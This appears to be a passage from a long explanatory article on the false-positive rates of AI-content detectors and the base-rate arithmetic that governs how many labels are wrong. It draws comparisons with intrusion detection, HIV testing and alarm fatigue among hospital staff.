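AI labels appear mostly on pictures and videos, but the larger tests are of commercial text detectors. Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human passages written before 2020, from novels, news, blogs, reviews and résumés, along with AI-written counterparts. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.11% and GPTZero 0.71%. An open-source detector based on the language model RoBERTa flagged 95%. Only Pangram met a false-positive cap of 0.5% while catching nearly all the AI text.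 It did worse on passages of fewer than 50 words, where it flagged 2.5% of human restaurant reviews. Captions and comments are often that short, so a false-positive rate measured on long passages would be too low for them.

Epoch AI's newer test used 495 passages of about 500 words each that well-known writers had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19. However, when AI models imitated a particular writer, the three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the imitations.

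These rates also depend on which verdicts lead to a label. Pangram and GPTZero can return "mixed" for text they classify as partly human and partly AI. In the admissions essays from before ChatGPT, Pangram's "AI" verdict alone flagged 0.3% of applicants on average. When Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" verdicts, the rate was between 6% and 12%, depending on the year. A platform that showed "AI info" for mixed verdicts would have to include them in its false-positive rate.

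### When the average hides a group

Originality.ai wrongly flagged about 4% of the human-written passages in Epoch AI's test as AI-generated. Of its 19 errors, 16 were on fiction. The false-positive rate was nearly 10% for fiction and about 1% for blog posts and scientific writing.

The best-known example concerns people writing in a second language. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese students and 88 by American eighth-graders. The average false-positive rate was 61.3% for the Chinese students and 5.1% for the Americans. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a later thesis that includes the study, reports that detectors flagged fewer of the Chinese students' essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them. The detectors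 seem to have misclassified plain, predictable wording as machine writing.

A newer study, *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026), tested three types of detector in Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. The simplest detector flagged 8.7% of non-native essays and 6.2% of essays by native schoolchildren, a difference that could be due to chance. Non-native writers made more grammatical mistakes, which made their text less predictable to a language model. The same detector flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT, so the kind of writing mattered more here than whether the writer was a native speaker.

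Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants writing in English, or for those who had taken an English test. This is better evidence about current commercial products, but the error rate was so low that only a few dozen applicants can have been flagged, too few to rule out a modest difference. The 2023 figures no longer describe the best detectors, but some free ones are still very unreliable. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had produced before ChatGPT, and the false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional human editing lowered one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it cannot measure bias against non-native writers, but it shows that style alone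 can change a detector's result.

Smaller differences are harder to interpret. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran a 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The forum is only a rough guide to who is autistic, and the detector is obsolete. Park and colleagues got a rate of 93% on manuscripts from what appears to be the same detector, so its results do not carry over between kinds of text.

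Some photographers can also face higher false-positive rates because of the kinds of pictures they take. Ten of the twelve image detectors in *LAION-Mobile* had similar error rates in bright and dim light, but one flagged 24.6 percentage points more of the pictures taken in very low light. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can cause false positives, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these. A platform therefore needs separate rates for categories such as night photographs, scanned film and news pictures, and the 3/*n* rule applies to each. To claim a rate under 0.1% for scanned film, it needs to test at least 3,000 film scans, however many other photographs it has tested.

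### Measuring after launch

A laboratory test covers only the items its designers included. After launch, the platform can draw a random sample of the labels it has displayed and find out how each post was made. This gives the wrong-label share, the fraction of displayed labels that are wrong. To calculate the false-positive rate, the platform also needs to estimate how many human-made items people uploaded, which depends on the base rate. The sample should include enough labels from each labeling route to show which route produces the errors.

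The difficult part is establishing how a post was made, which reviewers cannot do by looking. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports that 165 people judging deliberately difficult portraits were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Better evidence comes from the file as uploaded, before the platform stripped its metadata, and from earlier copies online. Creators can also supply unedited camera files, layered editing files or the frames taken just before and after. According to PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*, serious photography contests such as World Press Photo ask for the original camera file and the neighbouring frames, but most photographers do not have these for every picture.

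A second detector can help decide which cases to examine, but it cannot show whether the first detector's label was correct. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero classified as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated. Either detector could be wrong about each of those 108, and both could be wrong about some of the articles on which they agreed.

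Some cases will stay unresolved, and the platform should report them rather than drop them. Suppose it samples 400 labels, finds that 300 are right and 20 are wrong, and cannot decide the other 80. The share of wrong labels in the sample is then between 5% and 25%. Reporting 20 out of 320, or about 6%, would assume that the undecided cases resemble the decided ones. They may not, since it is particularly hard to prove that a snapshot is genuine when its owner kept no original.

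Counting successful appeals takes less work, but it will almost always undercount errors. Many creators never notice a label, do not know that they can object or do not think it worth the trouble. Some delete the post, as the reporter Brendan Keefe did, and others accept a false label to recover their audience. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, one affected creator in five appeals, and half of those can prove their case. The platform will then record 50 errors and calculate that 0.5% of its labels are wrong, when the true figure is 5%. Appeals are still a good way to discover new kinds of error, though some will come from people who did use a generative tool, as Peter Yan did.

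The platform has to repeat the measurement when cameras, editing tools, generators or its detector change. New phones and editing tools alter what human-made pictures look like, so they can raise the false-positive rate even if the detector stays the same. New generators mainly reduce the hit rate. Pandey's detection method caught 94–100% of images from four generators when it had exactly the right component of each one, but only 7–42% with a nearly identical version. If the platform responds by lowering its threshold or retraining its classifier, the false-positive rate will change too. Detector makers can also update their products without notice, as Epoch AI points out, so a platform that buys its detection should regularly retest the detector on a fixed set of genuine items and on pictures from each new generation of phones.

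## Working out what share of labels is wrong

How far viewers can trust a label depends on the detector and on the base rate, the share of posts that are AI-made. If a detector flags 1% of human-made posts, few of its labels will be wrong in a feed full of AI content, but most will be wrong in a feed with hardly any.

### From error rates to wrong labels

Call the false-positive rate F, the hit rate H and the base rate p. Correct labels cover Hp of all posts. Human-made posts make up 1 − p of the total, so wrong labels cover F(1 − p). Dividing the wrong labels by all labels gives the wrong-label share:

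wrong-label share = F(1 − p) / [F(1 − p) + Hp]

Suppose a platform checks a million posts, 2% of them AI-generated, using a detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The platform correctly labels 18,000 of the 20,000 AI-generated posts and wrongly labels 9,800 of the 980,000 human-made ones, so 35% of its labels are wrong. That share is very different when AI-generated posts are much more or less common.

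| AI-generated share of posts | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Wrong-label share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 85% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 25% | 225,000 | 7,500 | 3% |

The number of wrong labels hardly changes from row to row, because most posts are human-made in every row, but the number of correct labels does change. A viewer can reasonably trust this detector in a feed of digital art where a quarter of the posts are AI-generated, but should doubt most of its labels in a feed of local news photographs where almost none are.

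A missing label is less reassuring in a feed with more AI-generated posts, even though the labels there are more reliable. At a base rate of 0.2%, only 200 of about 988,000 unlabelled posts (about 0.02%) are AI-generated. At a base rate of 25%, about 3% are.

The ratio of wrong labels to correct ones is (F/H) × (1 − p)/p, so halving F halves the ratio. Raising H helps much less once H is already high. At a base rate of 2%, a perfect hit rate would reduce the share of labels that are wrong only from 35% to 33%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would reduce it to 21%.

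The formula can also be used to find the highest false-positive rate a platform can allow. Suppose the platform wants at most 5% of its labels to be wrong and has a hit rate of 90%. Its false-positive rate can be no higher than about 1.6% if a quarter of posts are AI-generated, 0.1% if 2% are, and 0.01% if 0.2% are.

### The same problem in other fields

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge how much a positive result means, which is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied this to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by break-ins. If software caught every break-in and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it had a more realistic hit rate of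 70% and the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would be real. If it caught every break-in but raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. Several systems had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would point to a real intrusion. He assumed a base rate for one imaginary network, but his conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. When a detector looks for something very rare, its false-positive rate limits its usefulness far more than its hit rate does.

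Deepfake researchers reached the same conclusion when they prepared the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition that Facebook launched in 2019. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is much higher on test sets than on ordinary uploads because test sets contain a far larger share of fakes. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (2019) proposed a weighted precision, which gives each false positive extra weight to make up for the shortage of genuine videos in the test set. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggested that fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake. At one in a million, a detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce about 111 wrong flags for every correct one. AI-generated content is now far more common, but particular kinds, such as fake footage of a local official, may still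 be about that rare.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes early HIV blood tests, whose manufacturers chose the thresholds for screening donated blood. The thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Estimated infection rates among the groups tested ranged from 30 per 100,000 for low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 for visitors to methadone clinics. One test had a hit rate of 92% and a false-positive rate of 5%. By the formula above, more than 99% of its positive results would be wrong among the donors, and about 6% among the clinic visitors.

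A second test makes positive results more reliable, but not always by enough. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for company employees, about 0.3% of whom had the virus. An employee who tested positive on both a screening test and a more conclusive one still had only a 13% chance of being infected. A platform that sends flagged posts to a second detector can expect some improvement too, but many of its labels may still be wrong where AI content is rare.

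The percentage a detector displays can also mislead. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an article on the mathematics of AI-text detection, explains that a verdict of "98% AI-generated" is the correct probability only at the base rate the detector's makers assumed when they calibrated the score. Suppose they used a test set that was half AI-generated. Among test items scored 98%, AI-generated ones would outnumber human-made ones 49 to 1. In a feed where 2% of posts are AI-generated, human-made posts outnumber AI-generated ones 49 to 1. The two ratios cancel out, so a post scored 98% there is as likely to be human-made as AI-generated.

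### How the threshold changes the result

A platform cannot choose its hit rate and false-positive rate separately. Signal detection theory explains why. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to describe how well a receiver could pick out a signal from noise, and psychologists, including David Green and John Swets, then applied it to human perception.

If a detector scores a large number of photographs and we plot how often each score occurs, the human-made photographs form a hump at low scores and the AI-generated ones form a hump at high scores. The humps overlap because some real photographs look generated and some generated pictures look real. The threshold is a vertical line across the plot. The share of the human-made hump to the right of the line is the false-positive rate, and the share of the AI-generated hump to its right is the hit rate. Moving the line to the left raises both rates.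 Plotting the hit rate against the false-positive rate for every position of the line gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

The simplest version of the theory assumes that both humps are bell curves of the same width. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). One pair of rates is enough to calculate it, as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left.

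Suppose d′ is 2.5, with the average human-made photograph scoring 0 and the average AI-generated one scoring 2.5. Only 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its centre, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. The average AI-generated photograph scores 0.17 above that threshold, so 57% of AI-generated photographs score above it. The table shows three thresholds and the labels each produces for a million posts, 2% of which are AI-generated.

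| Threshold | False-positive rate | Hit rate | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Wrong-label share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 80% | 16,100 | 49,000 | 75% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 57% | 11,400 | 9,800 | 46% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 28% | 5,600 | 980 | 15% |

This detector is good by the usual measures, with an AUC of about 0.96, but the platform has to miss nearly three-quarters of the AI content to get the share of wrong labels down to 15%.

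Labels on posts that score just above the threshold are wrong much more often than the average label. At the threshold of 2.33, the AI-generated curve is about 15 times as high as the human-made one, but human-made posts outnumber AI-generated ones by 49 to 1. Posts that only just qualify for a label therefore include more than three human-made ones for every AI-generated one, and about 77% of those labels are wrong, compared with 46% of all labels. When a platform lowers its threshold slightly to catch more AI content, the labels it adds are wrong much more often than the ones it already had.

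When Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" verdicts from GPTZero, a commercial text detector, as AI use and also accepted its less confident verdicts, the false-positive rate for single admissions essays rose about tenfold.

### A stricter threshold or a better detector

A stricter threshold moves the platform along the same curve, so it produces fewer wrong labels but misses more AI content. A better detector has a larger d′, which moves the whole curve and lets the platform raise its hit rate, lower its false-positive rate, or do some of both. For example, if d′ rises from 2.5 to 3.5 and the platform keeps its false-positive rate at 1%, the hit rate rises from 57% to 88%, but 36% of its labels are still wrong. If it keeps the hit rate at 57%, the false-positive rate falls to about 0.04% and only 4% of its labels are wrong.

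Swets and colleagues describe the same choice in breast cancer diagnosis. General radiologists read mammograms more accurately when they rated a checklist of features and received a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false-positive rate of 20%, they caught 80% of cancers, up from 67%. They could instead have kept catching 67% and reduced the false-positive rate to 8%. Among 1,000 patients at a referral hospital where 32% had cancer, the improvement could have meant 42 more cancers found or 82 fewer false alarms.

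Lowering a detector's threshold raises its hit rate without making it any better at telling AI content from human work. Swets and colleagues give the example of two mammogram readers, one with a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, the other with rates of 95% and 50%. The second reader finds more cancers, but the two distinguish cancer from healthy tissue almost equally well (d′ is about 1.7 for the first and 1.6 for the second). A vendor that announces a higher hit rate without giving the false-positive rate may only have lowered its threshold.

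### Where the bell curves fail

Real scores do not follow the simple model exactly. If the two humps were bell curves of equal width, the ROC would be a straight line with a slope of 1 when both axes are in standard deviations. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, collected measured curves from experimental psychology and practical fields such as medical imaging and weather forecasting. Straight lines fitted them well, but the slopes mostly lay between 0.5 and 1.5. A slope below 1 means that the scores of the things to be detected are more spread out than the other scores.

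Differences in slope matter a great deal at strict thresholds. Suppose three detectors all have a hit rate of 80% at a false-positive rate of 5%, but their curves have slopes of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the platform tightens the threshold until the false-positive rate is 0.1%, their hit rates fall to 55%, 28% and 9%. At a base rate of 2%, the shares of labels that are wrong are then 8%, 15% and 34%. A test only at the 5% false-positive rate would not reveal these differences.

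Real scores can also have heavy tails, meaning that more human-made photographs get extreme scores than a bell curve would predict. Suppose that half a percent of human-made photographs always get the highest possible score, perhaps because of unusual compression, while d′ stays at 2.5 for the rest and the base rate stays at 2%. A threshold that flags 1% of the other human-made photographs now gives a wrong-label share of 56%. Tightening it to 0.1% reduces the share only to 51%, and tightening it to 0.01% raises the share to 69%, because the platform loses correct labels while the half percent is still flagged at any threshold.

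Software faults can cause this kind of error. *Fusion Under Component Failure* describes a system that combines five scores from three detectors. When four of the scores were missing and the remaining one indicated a real image, the system gave a 99.85% probability of AI. Another fault gave the same document a probability of 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another. These examples come from one system built by one team, so they show that such errors are possible but not how common they are.

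That system was almost 95% accurate on a test set that was half AI-generated. *Fusion Under Component Failure* estimates that if 1% of content were AI-generated, the system's ordinary errors would leave 13% of its flags correct, compared with 57% for a single detector.

Metadata doesn't fit the model because it gives files no scores from which to calculate d′, but the wrong-label formula still applies. If 1% of human-made photographs carry a record of a trivial AI edit, and the platform labels every file that has such a record, its false-positive rate is at least 1% under any definition that exempts trivial edits.

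### Which base rate to use

The base rate in the formula varies with the definition of what deserves a label and with the subject of the posts. Among the 500 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined by eye, 177 were at least partly generated or manipulated, but only 75 were deepfakes. Deepfakes made up 11% of the posts found through keywords about public harm and 32% of those found through keywords about AI. If a detector caught 90% of deepfakes and wrongly labeled 1% of other posts, about 8% of its labels would be wrong in the first group and 2% in the second. An ordinary feed probably contains a smaller share of deepfakes than either group, because the researchers searched for subjects likely to attract them.

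AI content is also concentrated in certain accounts. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, studied posts about the 2024 US presidential election and classified about 12% of the images as AI-generated. Roughly 10% of the accounts that spread images spread 80% of the AI-generated ones.

Suppose that a platform has a similar pattern and an overall base rate of 2%. Of a million posts, 100,000 come from heavy users of AI, and 16,000 of those are AI-generated. With the same detector as before, 5.5% of the labels on these users' posts are wrong. The other 900,000 posts include only 4,000 AI-generated ones, and 71% of the labels on them are wrong. The platform's overall figure is still 35%, which is far from the rate for either group. Someone who mostly follows friends and news photographers will see labels that are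 usually wrong, and the owners of those accounts have the most reason to object.

The base rate is hard to estimate because doing so usually requires a detector, whose errors distort the estimate. Chen and colleagues identified AI images with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had scored 0.96 on a balanced test set on F1, a measure that combines precision and hit rate. The true share of AI images on X would be only about 4% if all the errors behind that score were false positives, and about 13% if they were all misses. The estimate for text is weaker still. Chen and colleagues classified 1.4% of posts as AI-generated, but a detector with a 1.4% false-positive rate would flag that many even if people had written every post.

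One correction is to estimate the detector's errors on material from the same source. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this for text on more than five million web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They treated every flag on pages collected before 2022 as a false positive, since language models had produced very little web text by then. Their main detector's threshold was supposed to give a false-positive rate of 1%, but the rate on the old pages was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for pages that combined English with another language. Errors also clustered on particular sites, apparently because the detector reacted to page templates.

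After correcting for such errors, Visokay and colleagues estimated that 29.5% of pages on .com sites contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with 5.8% on .gov sites. Suppose a detector catches 72.5% of AI text, roughly the rate they calculated for fully generated English text, and has a false-positive rate of 4.5% on both kinds of site. About 13% of its flags on .com pages would be wrong, as would about half of its flags on .gov pages. At the intended false-positive rate of 1%, those shares would be 3% and 18%. A platform that takes its false-positive rate and base rate from elsewhere can therefore badly misestimate the share of its labels that are wrong.

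The base rate also depends on which posts reach the classifier. Suppose that 2% of a million posts are AI-generated and that the platform labels 60% of those AI-generated posts from provenance signals, without errors. The classifier then checks the remaining 988,000 posts, of which 8,000 are AI-generated, a base rate of 0.8%. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it adds 7,200 correct labels and 9,800 wrong ones, so 58% of its labels are wrong. Counting the provenance labels as well, 34% of all labels are wrong. The classifier may do worse in practice, because people who remove provenance signals to deceive may also choose pictures that are hard to detect.

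The share of wrong labels that viewers see also depends on how many views each post gets. The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found had a median of 160,000 views, but they found them through the platforms' own search, which favours popular posts. If AI-generated posts get three times as many views as human-made ones, and 35% of labelled posts are wrongly labelled, about 15% of the labels people see are wrong.

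### As AI content grows

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. If posts on a platform followed a similar path, a detector's labels would become more trustworthy without any improvement in the software. For a detector that catches 90% of AI-generated posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, 35% of labels would be wrong when AI-generated posts made up 2% of the total, 17% at 5%, 9% at 10% and 3% at 25%.

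Photographers would not benefit, since the detector would still mislabel 1% of their pictures. Viewers might not benefit either, because new generators tend to reduce the hit rate. If AI-generated posts grew from 2% to 6% of the total while the hit rate fell from 90% to 30%, the platform would still add 18,000 correct labels per million posts, and about 34% of its labels would still be wrong.

Growth is also uneven. Between December 2021 and August 2026, the share of pages with AI text rose by 27 percentage points on .com sites but by only about 4 on .gov sites. If social media follows the same pattern, wrong labels will remain common in the parts of a platform where people still make almost everything themselves.

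## What false alarms do to hospital staff

Hospital staff have worked for decades with warnings that are mostly wrong. A patient monitor tracks signs such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and raises an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or its software detects a dangerous rhythm. Manufacturers choose sensitive limits because a missed emergency can kill. Since emergencies are rare, most alarms are false, just as most AI labels can be wrong in a feed with little AI content.

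Alarm fatigue means responding slowly or not at all to alarms after hearing many that needed no action. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) describe a death that drew American press attention to the problem in 2010. The patient's monitor had raised several alarms for a low heart rate, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. One death cannot show how common the problem is or prove that earlier alarms were why nobody reacted, but researchers have since counted alarms and filmed nurses to find out.

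### How many alarms are false

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the 77 beds of five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 a day for each bed, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. For each alarm they had a ten-second recording from seven electrocardiogram (ECG) leads, which show the heart's electrical activity from different angles, and blood pressure and oxygen signals where available. They classed an alarm for a stopped heart as false, for example, if any lead showed a heartbeat, if the pressure in the arteries had not dropped, or if the alarm had lasted over a minute and the medical record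 mentioned no emergency. The last criterion could count an emergency that staff missed as a false alarm, though a heart that stops for a minute rarely goes unrecorded.

Many of these errors had ordinary causes. When the heartbeat signal was weak in some leads, the software counted too few beats and reported a pause, even though another lead showed a clear rhythm. Pacemakers and a conduction fault called bundle branch block widen each beat on the ECG, so the software misclassified these beats as dangerous rhythms. A patient brushing their teeth could set off an alarm for a stopped heart. Unsuitable settings and persistent atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, added many more alarms.

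The 88.8% figure applies only to those six types of alarm. The 12,671 alarms were about 0.5% of the total. The nurse scientists did not judge the hundreds of thousands of alarms for blood pressure, breathing and oxygen.

### True alarms that need no action

A correct alarm may also not need a response. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, can kill if it lasts, but short runs often stop by themselves. According to *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016), the San Francisco monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Drew and colleagues found that 168 were true and that 93% of those were too brief to treat, which leaves about 12 worth acting on.

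In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) made the same distinction at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They called an alarm valid if it described the child's condition correctly, and actionable if it was valid and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. The table compares their results with those for ventricular tachycardia alarms in San Francisco.

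| | Children's intensive care | Children's ward | Ventricular tachycardia alarms, adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 24% | 61% | 96% |
| True, but no action needed | 63% | 38% | 4% |
| Action needed | 13% | 1% | 0.3% |

About three in four monitor alarms in children's intensive care were accurate, but only one in eight needed action. Better sensors or software would do little to reduce the rest, because most of them were accurate. To avoid them, a hospital has to widen the limits or delay the alarm. A delay would prevent many alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less.

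The 2016 review of 24 observational studies found that the share of alarms that were actionable ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, and from 20% to 36% on adult wards. Part of that range reflects the studies' very different definitions of an actionable alarm. Nearly every study took place in a single hospital.

### Do needless alarms slow nurses down?

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children for a total of 210 hours, using up to six cameras per room to capture the monitor, the child, and every door and window. For 647 alarms that could signal a serious problem and went off when no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the glass. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

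| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Estimated response time, intensive care | Estimated response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would other factors, and the researchers had too few nurses and patients to adjust for them. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours is probably busy. She may also have checked the child several times already and know that the sensor slips whenever he kicks. Most of the alarms the researchers timed needed no action, so a slow response did not necessarily put a child at risk.

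The raw response times on the ward were also less orderly than the estimates. The median was 9.8 minutes in the group with the fewest needless alarms and 8.3 minutes after 80 or more. But the slowest quarter of responses took almost an hour or longer after 80 or more needless alarms, compared with about 18 minutes or longer in the group with the fewest.

The same team then filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours between July 2014 and November 2015. This time they had enough data to adjust for other influences. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that, after this adjustment, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time, but several other circumstances did.

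| Circumstance | Median response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one child | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes with a year or more |
| Child's earlier alarms had needed action | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes if they had not |
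| No family in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes with family present |

Bonafide's team concluded that nurses use such clues to judge how likely an alarm is to signal danger. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, adds that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. This evidence suggests that nurses ignored alarms selectively and usually judged correctly which ones to ignore.

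But that average comes from at most 50 alarms, since only 50 of the 11,745 were actionable. The definition of "actionable" may also make the nurses look faster than they were. In the 2015 study, an alarm counted as actionable if someone acted on it or if reviewers thought someone should have. If the team kept that definition, an alarm that a nurse reached late, after the problem had passed, could easily have counted as needless.

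The 2017 result deserves more weight than the 2015 one because the study was larger and adjusted for staffing and the patient's condition. But it tested only the effect of alarms in the previous two hours. The monitors produced about 21 alarms an hour for each child, so a full-time nurse would hear tens of thousands a year. Nurses with at least a year's experience took twice as long to respond as newcomers, possibly because they had learned that most alarms mean little. They may also have been better at telling which ones mattered.

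*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) found that nurses responded selectively to alarms in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit, where each infant has a private room and nurses receive critical alarms on handheld devices. A camera took a picture every five seconds, and the researchers counted a response if a nurse entered the room within 90 seconds. Over 2,369 hours, ten infants set off 5,967 critical alarms. Nurses responded to 26% of the alarms that went off when no nurse was in the room.

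Compared with low-oxygen alarms, the odds of a response were 47% higher for slow-heartbeat alarms and 65% lower for ventilator alarms. Each additional 20 seconds of alarm raised the odds by 15%. This may be partly because a nurse on the way to the room can turn back when the alarm stops, and the median low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds.

Nurses also responded more to unstable infants than to those with chronic illness. After allowing for the type and length of alarm, the infant least likely to get a response had chronic lung disease and the most alarms (1,573). Fatigue could explain this, although an infant with 1,284 alarms was more likely than average to get a response. Ten infants are too few to show whether fatigue played a part, and Joshi and colleagues did not test whether responses slowed as alarms accumulated.

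The 2016 review found only one other study of alarm load and response time. On an adult ward, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for those with the fewest. They found no link between response time and the number of false alarms.

The more recent *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) measured how long staff took to confirm each of 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. The median was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. The high-severity time rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour, and the low-severity time by one second for every 4.8. The two busier hospitals had about 120 alarms an hour, and doubling that would delay confirmation by about one second for a serious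 alarm and about 25 seconds for a minor one. Staff may confirm an alarm without checking the patient, but they would be unlikely to confirm serious alarms this quickly if they had stopped noticing alarms.

### Distrust, dulling and lack of time

Staff might ignore alarms because they have learned that most are wrong, because they have heard the sound so often that they no longer notice it, or because they have too much else to do. People call all three alarm fatigue, but the remedies differ.

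Distrust depends on how often earlier alarms were wrong. A nurse can distrust one kind of alarm and still respond quickly to another, as the Philadelphia nurses did for lethal rhythms. They also responded faster to a child whose earlier alarms had needed action. The remedy is to make a larger share of alarms correct, by improving detection or switching off the least reliable types. Removing true and false alarms in equal proportion would give nurses no new reason to trust the rest. Psychologists have tested this in the laboratory, using warnings whose reliability they could control.

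Dulling depends on how many alarms there are, true or false. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, accordingly list too many true alarms as a possible cause. The remedy would be fewer alarms of every kind, or a change in how they sound or look. The adult-ward result fits dulling better than distrust, since the total number of alarms mattered and the number of false ones did not, but it fits lack of time just as well.

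In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these possible causes. They studied pop-up alerts in the electronic records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. About 1.27 million were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 were warnings about drug interactions and allergies. If repetition dulled clinicians, the researchers expected them to accept a new reminder less often as the months passed. They followed six new reminders shown to 46 clinicians and found no such decline.

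Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians with an above-median share of repeats accepted 17.0% of their reminders, compared with 25.4% for the others. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients or visits a year.

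Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they could not check over a million alerts by hand. If repeats are uninformative, the result supports distrust, or at least a habit of dismissing alerts that have proved useless before. But ignoring reminders may also cause the repeats, since a reminder to give a vaccine presumably returns until someone gives it. The test of dulling was also small, and an earlier study that they cite did find dulling. Over 36 weeks, the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35%.

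Their finding on workload is weak evidence against lack of time as the problem, since visits per year are a poor measure of how rushed each visit is. In the Philadelphia study, nurses who had only one child to look after responded three times as fast, which suggests that time does matter. They may have been faster partly because the hospital assigned them to the sickest children, or because they were closer to the room. If lack of time is the main problem, a hospital needs more nurses or fewer tasks for them, and more accurate alarms will help only by saving some trips to the bedside.

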